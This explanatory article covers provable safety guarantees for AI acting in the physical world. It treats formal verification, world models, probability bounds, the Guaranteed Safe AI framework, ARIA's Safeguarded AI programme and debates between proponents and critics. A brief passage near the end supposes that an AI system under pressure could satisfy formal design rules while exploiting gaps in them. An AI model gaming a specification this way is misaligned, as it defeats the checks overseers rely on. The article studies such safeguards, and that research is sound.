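# Provable guarantees about AI systems in the physical world: probability bounds, safety margins and the limits of proof

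## What a proof about a physical system says

A provable guarantee about an AI system is a theorem that limits what the system can do or how likely it is to cause harm. Computer scientists have proved theorems about ordinary programs since Alan Turing did so in 1949. They call this formal verification, and have since applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers and some aircraft controllers. In the past few years, a group of researchers has proposed extending it to AI systems that act in the physical world, such as those that drive cars or balance a power grid. The difficulty is an old one, which is that a proof applies only to a description of a system, and no description of a car in traffic is exact. Much of the work therefore aims for a weaker result than proof that harm is impossible. It usually tries to prove that the probability of harm stays below some small number, ideally for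 every description consistent with the evidence.

### Deduction from premises

A proof shows that its conclusion is true if its premises are, but it gives no reason to believe the premises. In pure mathematics this hardly matters, because mathematicians choose their axioms. The premises of a proof about a machine are claims about metal, water and electricity, and somebody has to find out whether they are true.

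Suppose a domestic water heater has a thermostat that reads the temperature once a minute, and the heating element runs for the next minute only if the reading is below 60°C. We can prove that water starting cold never passes 62°C. The proof uses two premises about the physics: a minute of heating warms the water by at most 2 degrees, and the water does not get warmer while the element is off. If one reading is at most 62°C, the next must be too. When the reading is below 60°C, a minute of heating leaves the water below 62°C, and when it is 60°C or more, the element stays off and the temperature does not rise. Since the water starts below 62°C, every later reading is at most 62°C. The proof covers an unlimited number of readings, which testing cannot do.

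A heater of this design can still boil. The contacts of its relay (the switch that carries the heating current) may weld together, which keeps the element on whatever the thermostat reads. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to heaters that satisfy its premises, and a heater with welded contacts violates one of them. The proof gives a *conditional guarantee*, a statement of the form "if the world model holds, then the safety claim holds", where the *world model* is the mathematical description of how the machine and its surroundings change. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for the field, includes the same condition when it credits formal verification with a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions".

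A proof that holds only under a stated condition can leave out most of what people care about. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) describes the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover the physical descent, or even a defective transistor in the computer that ran the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software.

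### States, trajectories and limits

The *state* of a system is a full description of it at one moment, and the *state space* is the set of all such descriptions. For the heater as modelled so far, a state consists of the water temperature and whether the element is on. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the heater passes through, for instance (20, on), (21.8, on), (23.5, on) and so on until the readings reach 60. *Limiting behaviour* is what the system tends to as time grows without bound. The water temperature ends up drifting up and down around 60 degrees, whether it began at 20 or at 40.

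Many different trajectories can have the same limiting behaviour. A heater that boils over on its first day and works perfectly afterwards has the same limit as one that never boils over, but the difference in trajectory matters to anyone standing next to it on the first day.

The choice of state space also determines which questions a proof can address. If the state includes only temperature and element, the model has no trajectory on which the relay welds, so no proof about that model can cover welding. The engineer has to enlarge the state to a triple (temperature, element, relay sound or welded) before trying to prove anything about that danger.

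### Four claims about one heater

Once the model includes the relay, we can no longer prove that the heater *never* boils, at least without a second cut-out, because some trajectories lead to boiling.

It may still be possible to prove a *probability bound*. Suppose the heater switches off 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, and each time the contacts weld with probability one in 20 million. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the risk for the year is at most 7,300 × 0.00000005 = 0.000365. This proves the claim that the heater fails with probability at most 0.001 in a year.

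But nobody knows that the welding probability is exactly one in 20 million. The manufacturer might be able to justify a range, say from one in 100 million to one in 10 million, with the probability perhaps drifting within that range as the contacts wear. Repeating the calculation with the highest probability throughout gives 0.00073. The 0.001 claim therefore holds *for every model in the set*, and the engineer doesn't need to know which one is right. A larger set can invalidate the guarantee. If the evidence cannot exclude one in 5 million, the worst case rises to 0.00146, which exceeds 0.001 even though the heater is the same.

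The remaining claim is that the heater fails *ever more rarely as time goes on*. For example, a controller that learns from experience might come with a proof that its probability of boiling in year *n* is at most 1/*n*. That probability goes to zero, but the bound is 1 in the first year, which excludes nothing, and reaches 0.001 only in year 1,000. A proof that a heater never boils would imply all the weaker claims, but a claim about the limit alone implies no useful bound for any particular year. A heater that meets the 0.001 bound this year may also become more dangerous as it ages, so that bound doesn't imply the claim about the limit either.

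### Chance, and not knowing the chances

That example involves two kinds of uncertainty. The first is whether the relay will weld on a given day, an event to which the model assigns a probability. The second is which welding probability is correct, and there may not be enough evidence to assign probabilities to the possible answers. When the available evidence does not reduce to a single probability distribution, economists and statisticians call this *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight.

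The difference changes the calculation. Suppose relays come from two factories. Relays from the first factory weld with probability one in 100 million per switching and those from the second with probability one in 5 million, so the yearly risks are about 0.00007 and 0.00146. If warehouse records show that half of the stock comes from each factory, a buyer can average the two figures to get about 0.00077, and the heater passes. Without records, the buyer has no basis for any weighting. A guarantee then has to cover a heater with a relay from the worse factory, and that heater fails. A Bayesian, who expresses every kind of ignorance as a probability, would still choose weights, and might well choose half and half, but the bound would then depend on a number that nobody measured. The alternative is to consider a set of distributions (a *credal set*, if it is closed and convex) and prove the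 claim for the worst of them.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) brought several research programmes of this type under one definition. Its seventeen authors include the machine-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper defines a *guaranteed safe* AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together. The *world model* describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is an algorithm that establishes how far the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

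If the heater's thermostat is replaced with a neural network that has learned to heat when electricity is cheap, the world model now covers the water, the relay, the electricity price and the people who draw baths. The specification is that the water boils with probability at most 0.001 in a year. The verifier computes an upper bound on that probability from the network and the world model. A large part of the framework's appeal is that nobody has to understand why the network heats when it does, as long as the bound is low enough. Whether a verifier can compute a useful bound for a large network is a separate question.

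An appendix to the paper gives the formal version. A policy $\pi$ (the AI system) maps each history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over next actions. A world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)),$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions and $O$ the set of observations. $\Delta$ stands for "probability distributions over" and $\mathcal{P}$ for "sets of". For each state and action, then, the model returns a *set* of distributions over what the system observes next and which state follows. A specification $\psi$ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the verifier's answer falls within a permissible range. For the heater, $\psi$ could be the highest probability of boiling within a year that any distribution in the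 model allows, and the permissible range would run from 0 to 0.001.

Knightian uncertainty enters through that $\mathcal{P}$. Dalrymple and colleagues call handling both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty a key challenge for the world model. They suggest using Knightian uncertainty for human behaviour, which nobody can model both accurately and legibly. The model can list the ways a person might behave without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must then confirm that the specification holds for each one, which for the heater means every pattern of baths. Two years later, combining the two kinds of uncertainty was still a research goal. A programme at ARIA, a British government research funder, grew out of the same ideas. Its director, Nora Ammann, lists a modelling framework that accommodates both kinds among the programme's theoretical aims in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), and describes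 progressing towards it from deterministic to probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models.

Under the definition, the specification should also encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally reached by collective deliberation, so the engineer should not be the one to choose the figure of 0.001. The world model should cover *all* potential future effects that matter to the specification, using conservative overapproximation if feasible, which means allowing for everything the real system might do and possibly more. The guarantee depends mostly on this condition about effects, but the verifier cannot check it because it takes the model as given. For example, a verifier given the heater model without the relay would have certified the heater.

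Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, specifications and verifiers on separate scales, of which the verifier scale is the longest. At level 0 for world models, assumptions about the world are only implicit in the training data. Higher levels include trained black-box simulators, then causal models that human experts have audited, and level 4 requires sound abstractions of physical law. Level 5 uses no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Specifications range from none at all to a complete encoding of everything humans might want. A hand-written rule about one tractable property, like the heater's, is at level 3 of 7.

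| Level | What the verifier supplies |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, so that outsiders can audit and compare results |
| 3 | Test templates with randomly chosen details, plus automated evaluations |
| 4 | An automated tool that picks each new input in the light of earlier responses |
| 5 | The same, with access to the system's internal states |
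| 6 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | The same, but starting where trouble seems most likely |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A *sound* bound is never below the true probability of failure in the model, though it may be far above it. Levels 6 and 7 again concern limiting behaviour, this time of the verifier's estimate, which converges as computation grows. If the computation stops at any finite point, there is no known bound on how far off the estimate still is. Level 8 provides such a bound. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for level 8 or higher for strong guarantees, but their definition of a guaranteed safe system also admits guarantees that hold only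 asymptotically. They also regard level 9 as sufficient where the verifier produces a formal proof, since a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that no person could read.

The grades measure only the verifier's work. The short argument that the water never passes 62 degrees would earn a 10, but a heater with a welded relay can still exceed that temperature. For the most capable AI systems, even the verifier's part is not yet possible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concluded in 2025 that existing methods could not give strong assurance about how such systems behave.

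People disagree about what such a bound is worth. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a model can be true without being exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is correct at 20 and at 45, and for many safety claims that is enough. Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least requires writing them down. Dickson expects guarantees about rough approximations of behaviour over short periods, and thinks that the models for the threats people worry about most will not exist in time. He also takes the framework's advocates to be promising failure rates of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe disputes this in a reply, since a specification may itself be a bound on the probability of harm. That reply doesn't address a stronger objection from a critic in the comments under Ammann's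 essay, who calls it "risible" to claim that overapproximations can be sound without being vacuous. The relay example shows the difficulty, because the set of models has to be wide enough to contain the real heater, and at one in 5 million it was already too wide for the bound to pass.

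## The gap between the model and the world

In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), Steve Omohundro asked a mailing list of researchers what puzzled them about proofs in physics and engineering. Jobst Heitzig replied that people can only prove things about a formal model and that every model is somewhat wrong, so he could not tell what such a proof guarantees. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had argued that only mathematical proof will protect people from powerful AI systems. That summer Omohundro was also defending this view against Andrew Dickson, the critic who raised the Mars lander example, who gives five reasons to expect no strong proofs about AI systems in the physical world any time soon.

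### Rules, complexity and starting conditions

A proof needs a complete set of rules, and Dickson thinks physics, chemistry and biology do not have one. He uses driverless cars as his test case because developers have invested millions in them and lives are at risk. Engineers formally verify the models inside a car's software, but no manufacturer ships a car with a proof that it will not crash.

Omohundro replied that the rules exist. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for every experiment at energies below about $10^{11}$ electronvolts, except in extreme conditions such as those near black holes, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Another participant in the debate countered that nobody can calculate everyday events from those rules. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen ice could not work out how water freezes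 under pressure. So engineers measure how materials behave and base their models on the measurements. Even if fundamental physics is complete, these models are trustworthy only in the range where somebody has checked them.

Dickson also thinks that the threats people worry about most are too complicated to model. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of two billion atoms, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has some 36 trillion cells. The developer of a chatbot that might spread misinformation would not even know whose mind to model, since anyone might repost its answer, and a true statement can mislead out of context.

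Dickson's third objection is that even a perfect model needs to start from the right state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain. The map took 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct its errors by hand.

Omohundro's answer to this is that simulation is only one way of proving things about a model. His example is a weight on a spring, with mass $m$, stiffness $k$ and displacement $x$, which obeys

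$$m\ddot{x} = -kx.$$

The total energy of a weight on a frictionless spring, $E = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot{x}^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, is constant. The first term cannot be negative, so $\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2 \le E$, and the weight always stays within $\sqrt{2E/k}$ of its resting point. An upper limit on the starting energy is enough to establish a bound, without computing the trajectory or measuring the starting position exactly. The bound also holds if the real spring has friction, because friction only lowers the energy. But it can fail if someone keeps pushing the weight, because pushing can add energy. Dickson's worry is about modelling errors like this one.

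It is unclear how far the trick extends. Another participant thought such simplifications highly unlikely for complex systems built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems would be hard to predict in detail, and said he would constrain them and prove that they stay within the constraints.

### A lock on the DNA synthesiser

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, discussed the proposal in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He interprets it as requiring the machine to verify that each sequence is safe for humans, which he thinks would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says nobody knows what all the DNA in the human body is, and he roughly estimates that 40% of the RNA is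 unknown. The proof would also need quantum chemistry.

Omohundro says he wants something much simpler. The synthesiser would make only sequences that carry a digital signature from a government database or a review committee, and secure hardware would erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. The proof would cover the signature check and the hardware, and people would still decide which sequences are dangerous. This answers the objection about microbiology, but it changes what the proof establishes from "this machine makes nothing harmful" to "this machine makes nothing unsigned". The first claim follows from the second only if no dangerous sequence is ever signed.

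Dickson suspects that weakening the claim to a probability hardly helps, because a proof that harm is less than 50% likely would need almost as detailed a model of viruses and bodies as a proof that it is impossible. He asked for counterexamples, and the lock is at least a partial one, since an engineer can estimate how often a tamper sensor fails without knowing any virology. He adds, more convincingly, that a synthesiser that makes a pathogen 1% of the time is of little use to anyone.

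Signatures work where the AI system must pass through a narrow checkpoint before it can cause harm. One participant, a self-described proponent of programs that carry their own proofs, gave an example with no such checkpoint. Suppose a program must never send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. Programmers can hope to prove that their own program withstands attack, but to prove it harmless to every other machine, they would need a model of each one, including its undiscovered bugs.

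Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that the guaranteed safe AI framework only shifts the problem to the world model, since somebody still has to convince him that the model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time listing what could go wrong and why, though he wants formal verification as one method among several. His list would be close to an honest statement of a proof's premises. A proof adds something to the list when the premises interact, because it covers every combination of events they allow, and a person reading the list will miss some. He sees no prospect of such proofs for the neural network itself, because a few billion parameters are already far beyond what verification tools can handle, and a proof that treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact is about a different system.

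Dickson's remaining objections concern help from AI and the identity of the machine. He grants that AI will speed up proving, but he considers modelling the harder work. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on it, and he doubts that adding AI systems of only human ability would make enough difference before it is too late. Omohundro expected AI provers at the level of a human PhD by 2026. These would produce proofs faster, but they would not supply the models the proofs need, such as a map of a person's brain.

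A proof about a synthesiser describes a design, and the buyer has no simple way to know that the machine matches it down to the last transistor and has no back door. A chatbot's user cannot inspect anything. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspection. Omohundro would use tamper-evident hardware and verifiable records of where each part came from. Ammann's list of the British programme's unsolved problems includes how an outsider could know that a proof applies to the system in question.

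### Designing for proof, layer by layer

Omohundro's replies rest on the view that engineers should design a system so that a proof of its safety exists, rather than take an arbitrary system and try to prove it safe. No method can settle every question about every program, but an engineer needs to settle only a few questions about one program, and can avoid the difficult cases. For instance, if a search might run for an unpredictable time, the designer can have the system stop it after a second and switch to a safe default, which gives the running time a provable limit.

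Chip designers have followed this advice longer than most, with mixed results. One team divided its problem into parts for verification and needed seven and a half hours of computing to verify a double-precision division circuit. For whole chips, designers still depend on simulation and random tests.

Engineers also use what Omohundro calls a stack of models. For a chip, the top model is digital logic, where every signal is a 0 or a 1. Below it are the physical layout and then the electrodynamics of the materials. Each layer justifies the one above it. If the layout obeys the factory's design rules, the voltages stay in the ranges that count as 0 and 1, and the digital logic holds. The guarantees form a chain, each conditional on the one below it, so physical evidence has to support only the lowest one directly.

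Someone still has to choose the level of description at which to prove the safety claim. In 2024 a container ship lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A participant in the debate asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The problem is impossibly large at the level of basic physics and trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. Omohundro replied that nobody can prevent physical failures in general, but engineers can bound their probability and limit the damage. The heater's 0.001 bound is a claim of this weaker kind.

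In 2015 researchers published a formal verification of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US aviation regulator later deployed. The proof covered part of the problem and assumed that the aircraft respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical faults. The researchers used simulations to investigate further many of the issues that the proof had uncovered.

### A car that keeps its distance

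David Manheim, who supports work on provable safety, chose the self-driving car to show that proofs can say something about physical systems. He relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules in mathematical form. One of them concerns pedestrians. Suppose the car is moving at speed $v$ and takes a time $\rho$ to respond, during which it may even be accelerating at a rate $a$, and then brakes at a rate $b$. By school physics it travels

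$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

before it stops. The rule requires that a car responding in this way never comes within 50 centimetres of the pedestrian.

In a made-up but plausible example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) takes half a second to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s². It needs 15.3 metres to stop, so it must start responding at least 15.8 metres from a pedestrian to stop half a metre short. The formula is a theorem, but this result holds only if the car brakes at 6 m/s² or more, which depends on the tyres and asphalt. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 3 m/s², the same car hits the pedestrian at about 27 km/h. If the designer assumes 3 m/s² from the start, the proof also covers wet roads, but the car has to slow to 26 km/h at that distance.

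The rules also depend on what other people do. If someone runs out from behind a van 5 metres ahead, the car covers 5 metres before it starts to brake, and no controller can avoid the collision. RSS handles this by assigning responsibility, so the claim is that a car that follows the rules does not *cause* accidents. Manheim first wrote that such cars would only *have* accidents if their sensors were wrong. He changed "have" to "cause" after a critic objected that the road may be slippery, that the software may misread its layout, and that real pedestrians do not follow RSS. He defends the narrower claim by arguing that if a system were safe only when nobody around it ever came to harm, the only safe AI would be a dictator powerful enough to control everyone. A court or an insurer could use a guarantee about fault, but it doesn't give pedestrians the probability of being hit, which depends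 on how often people run out from behind vans.

Manheim suggests letting an unverified AI system drive while simple, proven code blocks any action that breaks the rules. Another commenter expected such code either to restrict the car too much for it to drive well or to allow actions that nobody could prove safe. The drop from 36 to 26 km/h is a small example of the first problem. Manheim thinks that speeds and distances, at least, are easy to check.

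The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich raised a broader objection. He wrote that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the proof would depend on the car having exactly the right level of uncertainty about things it has never encountered, and roads contain toddlers, deer, kangaroos and new kinds of scooter. He proposed calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions". Researchers would state their assumptions openly and measure progress by how far they can reduce them. Manheim adopted the phrase in his title.

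Ranking proofs by how weak their assumptions are works well when one assumption implies another. Any road that allows braking at 6 m/s² also allows braking at 3 m/s², so a proof that assumes only 3 m/s² is better than one that assumes 6 m/s². But with a premise about brakes and a premise about pedestrians, neither implies the other, so comparing them requires estimating how likely each is to be false.

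### Adding the doubt to the bound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to include that likelihood. They were concerned with very low estimates of very large risks, such as the risk that a particle collider destroys the Earth. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the event that the argument about it is sound. A report that gives the probability of catastrophe really gives $P(X \mid A)$, because its authors cannot allow for their own undetected mistakes. The probability that people care about is

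$$P(X) = P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A) + P(A)\,P(X \mid A).$$

Neither $P(A)$ nor $P(X \mid \neg A)$ can exceed 1. Putting 1 in place of each gives an upper bound that needs only two numbers:

$$P(X) \le P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A).$$

The probability that an AI system causes harm is at most the proved bound plus the probability that the model is inadequate. If the proved bound is one in a million and there is a 1% chance that the model is inadequate, the total is 0.010001, or about 1%. Making the proved bound a thousand times smaller would lower the total only to 0.010000001, while halving the chance that the model is inadequate would roughly halve it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ at a conference on catastrophic risks. By this arithmetic, no argument that people have produced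 could support a probability that small.

Ord and colleagues ask for an *adequate* model, one that predicts the relevant features at the required precision, so the doubt is not 100% even though, as Heitzig points out, all models are wrong. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes but useless for electron orbitals. When the model is a set of possibilities, it is adequate if something in the set is close enough to the real system for the claim at hand. Widening the set raises the proved bound and lowers the doubt. For the heater, the narrower set of welding probabilities gave a yearly bound of 0.00073, and the wider one gave 0.00146, which was too high to pass. Suppose the chance that the real relay is outside the set is 1% for the narrower set and 0.1% for the wider one. Adding these chances to the bounds gives totals of 0.01073 and 0.00246. The wider set has a much lower total even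 though it failed the test, but both totals are more than double the 0.001 limit.

The inequality gives an upper bound, and the actual risk may be far lower. In an example that Ord and colleagues use, the reported probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in the argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of the catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Doubt raises the estimate in such cases because the reported probability is so low that almost any alternative is higher. Doubt does not always have this effect. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of a man who enters a lottery that may be fixed. There is no more reason to think it is fixed in his favour than in anyone else's, so his estimated chance of winning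 does not change.

It helps to divide the doubt into its sources. Ord and colleagues separate the theory, the model derived from it and the calculations, and get

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C),$$

where $T$, $M$ and $C$ are the events that each is in order. Calculations go wrong more often than one might hope. Studies of hospitals imply that 1–2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors. A machine-checked proof brings $P(C)$ close to 1 but does nothing for the other two. If theory, model and calculation had probabilities of 0.999, 0.99 and 0.99, a perfect proof checker would reduce the total doubt from about 2.1% to 1.1%, and it would stay there however good the checker became.

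It is harder to say whether anyone can bound the rest. No one can fully account for the chance that an argument is unsound, because that would take a further argument, which might also be unsound. Historical error rates give a rough idea of that chance. Retraction data suggest that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be withdrawn under close scrutiny. But many flawed papers are never withdrawn, so this is a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, and a guarantee needs an upper limit. Omohundro himself would like provable estimates of how likely physical assumptions are to hold, but doubts that the philosophical groundwork for them exists.

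A second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. But independence is hard to achieve. Two engineers who learned about heaters from a textbook that never mentions relays will both leave relays out.

Engineers can also reduce the harm that follows from a wrong model. One of the programme's aims, according to Ammann, is run-time monitoring, in which software checks whether incoming observations fit the model. In the heater example, the original model rules out readings above 62°C. Water that warms by at most 2 degrees a minute takes at least 20 minutes to get from 60°C to boiling, so a monitor would detect a reading above 62°C in time for a second switch to cut the power. In the car example, there is only half a second to respond. Somebody also has to keep the monitor running, and Dietterich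 points to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who has documented how complex systems drift towards greater risk as organisations cut budgets and lose staff.

### An opponent who looks for the false assumption

This reasoning assumes that flaws in a model turn up by chance, which is wrong if somebody is searching for them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model of a DNA synthesiser has a flaw, and that ordinary use would trigger the flaw in one year out of a thousand. The risk from the flaw is then one in 100,000 a year. An attacker who can find any flaw that exists raises it to 1%. The ceiling on the risk doesn't change, because it was calculated by assuming that a wrong model always leads to harm, but the attacker removes the reason for thinking that the real risk is far below it.

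An attacker can also make a true assumption false. Programmers assume that a memory cell keeps its value until a program writes to it, and in ordinary use it does. In the Rowhammer attack, which Omohundro cites as a problem for his own stack of models, a program accesses certain memory cells repeatedly until bits in nearby cells flip. The program can extract cryptographic keys this way. Years of trouble-free operation would have been little evidence about the chance of such an attack, since nobody was trying it. A long list of assumptions increases the risk because the attacker needs only one to fail. If a guarantee rests on 20 independent assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 18%.

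Omohundro wants proofs because a low average failure rate does not protect against an attacker who searches for the rare input that fails, whereas a proof can cover every attack in a specified class. Dickson agrees that a low average failure rate is not enough, but infers that the guarantees would have to be nearly certain, which the available physical models cannot support. Omohundro's case is strongest for software, where the model can be almost exact, and weaker when the attacks include physical ones.

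Omohundro suggested writing the design rules for bridges in a formal language so that an AI system could prove that its design follows them. A critic answered that, if he wanted to, he could easily design a bridge that followed every rule and still fell down. The rules have a good record because the people who use them are trying to build bridges that stand. Omohundro agreed that current practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. An AI system under pressure to find any design that passes could exploit gaps in the rules even if making the bridge fall was not its goal.

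### What ARIA set out to do, and what it changed

The largest public attempt to get such guarantees for physical systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British agency ARIA. In the programme's original thesis in early 2024, its first director, David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI framework, proposed bounding the probability of an unsafe trajectory for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. His sample specification sets a limit of one in 10,000 on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. Teams of people would audit the world models, because trust in the result would depend entirely on them. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported that the agency compared the guarantees to safety standards in nuclear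 power and passenger aviation.

The programme had three parts. One would build the modelling language and proof checker, another would train AI controllers that come with verified bounds, and the third would use such a controller in a real setting, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple presented each part as a test of a sceptical claim. The first claim was that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. He also hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to use frontier AI only inside systems with such guarantees.

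In November 2025 ARIA stopped the second phase of the training work shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably soon arrive without his funding. He wanted to broaden the tools instead, and named a formally verified firewall as his leading candidate for a demonstration, partly because feedback comes much faster in information technology and he now expected AI to change society sooner.

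ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications, although the first-phase projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. The applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than open access through a chat interface, on the assumption that companies might hold back their riskiest models. ARIA's stated reason, on its programme page, is that the pace of AI progress had proved this assumption wrong.

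In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann, the new director, moves £18 million from machine learning to tools and makes cybersecurity the first application. She writes that an international agreement to deploy AI only behind verified safeguards has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Her main precedent is a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. In that programme, verified software, including an operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real machines, one of which was a manned helicopter.

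ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI, the urgency of cyberattacks and the politics of deployment, not to any finding that guarantees about physical systems are impossible. These reasons would have applied even if the physical proofs had been going well, so the change gives Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds little direct support. It also leaves the original claim without its main test, because ARIA cancelled the call that was to follow up the physical applications. The new first target is software, where even the critics expect proofs to work. Ammann still lists energy grids, transport and medical devices among later uses, with guarantees "relative to a formal model". He has not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

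## Sets of probabilities in place of single numbers

The 0.001 bound on the heater held for a range of welding probabilities, so the engineer never had to choose one. Statisticians and philosophers call the theory of such ranges *imprecise probability*. Two of its main books are *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) by the philosopher Isaac Levi and *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) by the statistician Peter Walley. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, Levi thought that someone can look at the evidence with a clear head and conclude that any single number would be arbitrary.

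### Upper and lower probability

Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. The *lower probability* and *upper probability* of an event $A$ are the smallest and largest values that members of the set give it:

$$\underline{P}(A) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{C}} p(A), \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{C}} p(A).$$

The member of the set that makes $A$ most likely also makes $\neg A$ least likely, so $\overline{P}(A) = 1 - \underline{P}(\neg A)$. With the manufacturer's range, the heater's lower probability of boiling within a year is about 0.00007 and its upper probability is about 0.00073. Its lower probability of not boiling within the year is therefore about 1 - 0.00073 = 0.99927.

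A set of probability distributions contains more information than the ranges it gives for individual events. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing blue is between 0 and 2/3, and so is the probability of drawing yellow. Adding the upper ends of these ranges gives an upper bound of 4/3 for drawing blue or yellow, but every distribution in the set gives exactly 2/3. Similarly, an engineer who bounds the probabilities of two hazards separately and adds the results gets a valid bound on the probability that at least one occurs, but it may be loose.

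"Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. Levi wanted this because someone torn between two distributions should not rule out the compromises between them. Averaging cannot raise the upper probability of an event, since the average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one. But it can make independent events dependent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example with two events that are independent under each of two distributions. Each event has probability 1/3 under one distribution and 2/3 under the other. In the half-and-half average, each event has probability 1/2, but the probability that both happen is 5/18, not the 1/4 that independence would require.

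Convexity also determines which rules a regulator can enforce. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) consider a regulator who sees only test results and issues licences whose value depends on those results. They prove that such licences can deter every non-compliant company and keep every compliant one exactly when the non-compliant distributions of test results form a credal set. Suppose a rule requires at least 75% on each of two tests. A company has one model that scores 100% and 60%, and another that scores 60% and 100%. Neither model complies, but if the company picks one at random for each query, it averages 80% on both tests and passes. A single limit on the probability of harm doesn't have this loophole, because randomly mixing two systems that are both over the limit produces a system that is also over it.

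### Buying and selling prices

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, interpreted a probability as a price. If your probability of rain is 0.3, you will pay up to 30p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and you will sell such a ticket for 30p or more. In 1961 C.A.B. Smith questioned whether the two prices have to be the same. Walley built his theory on the idea that they can differ, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* recounts. The *lower expectation* of a gamble $f$ is the most you would pay for it, and the *upper expectation* is the least you would sell it for. In terms of the credal set,

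$$\underline{E}(f) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{C}} E_p[f], \qquad \overline{E}(f) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{C}} E_p[f] = -\underline{E}(-f).$$

Suppose a ticket pays £10,000 if the heater boils this year. A cautious trader using the manufacturer's range would buy it for up to about 73p, sell it for £7.30 or more, and do neither at prices in between. The forum post *Imprecise Probability I* compares this gap to a bid-ask spread, and mentions that the sets used in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents, are more general still.

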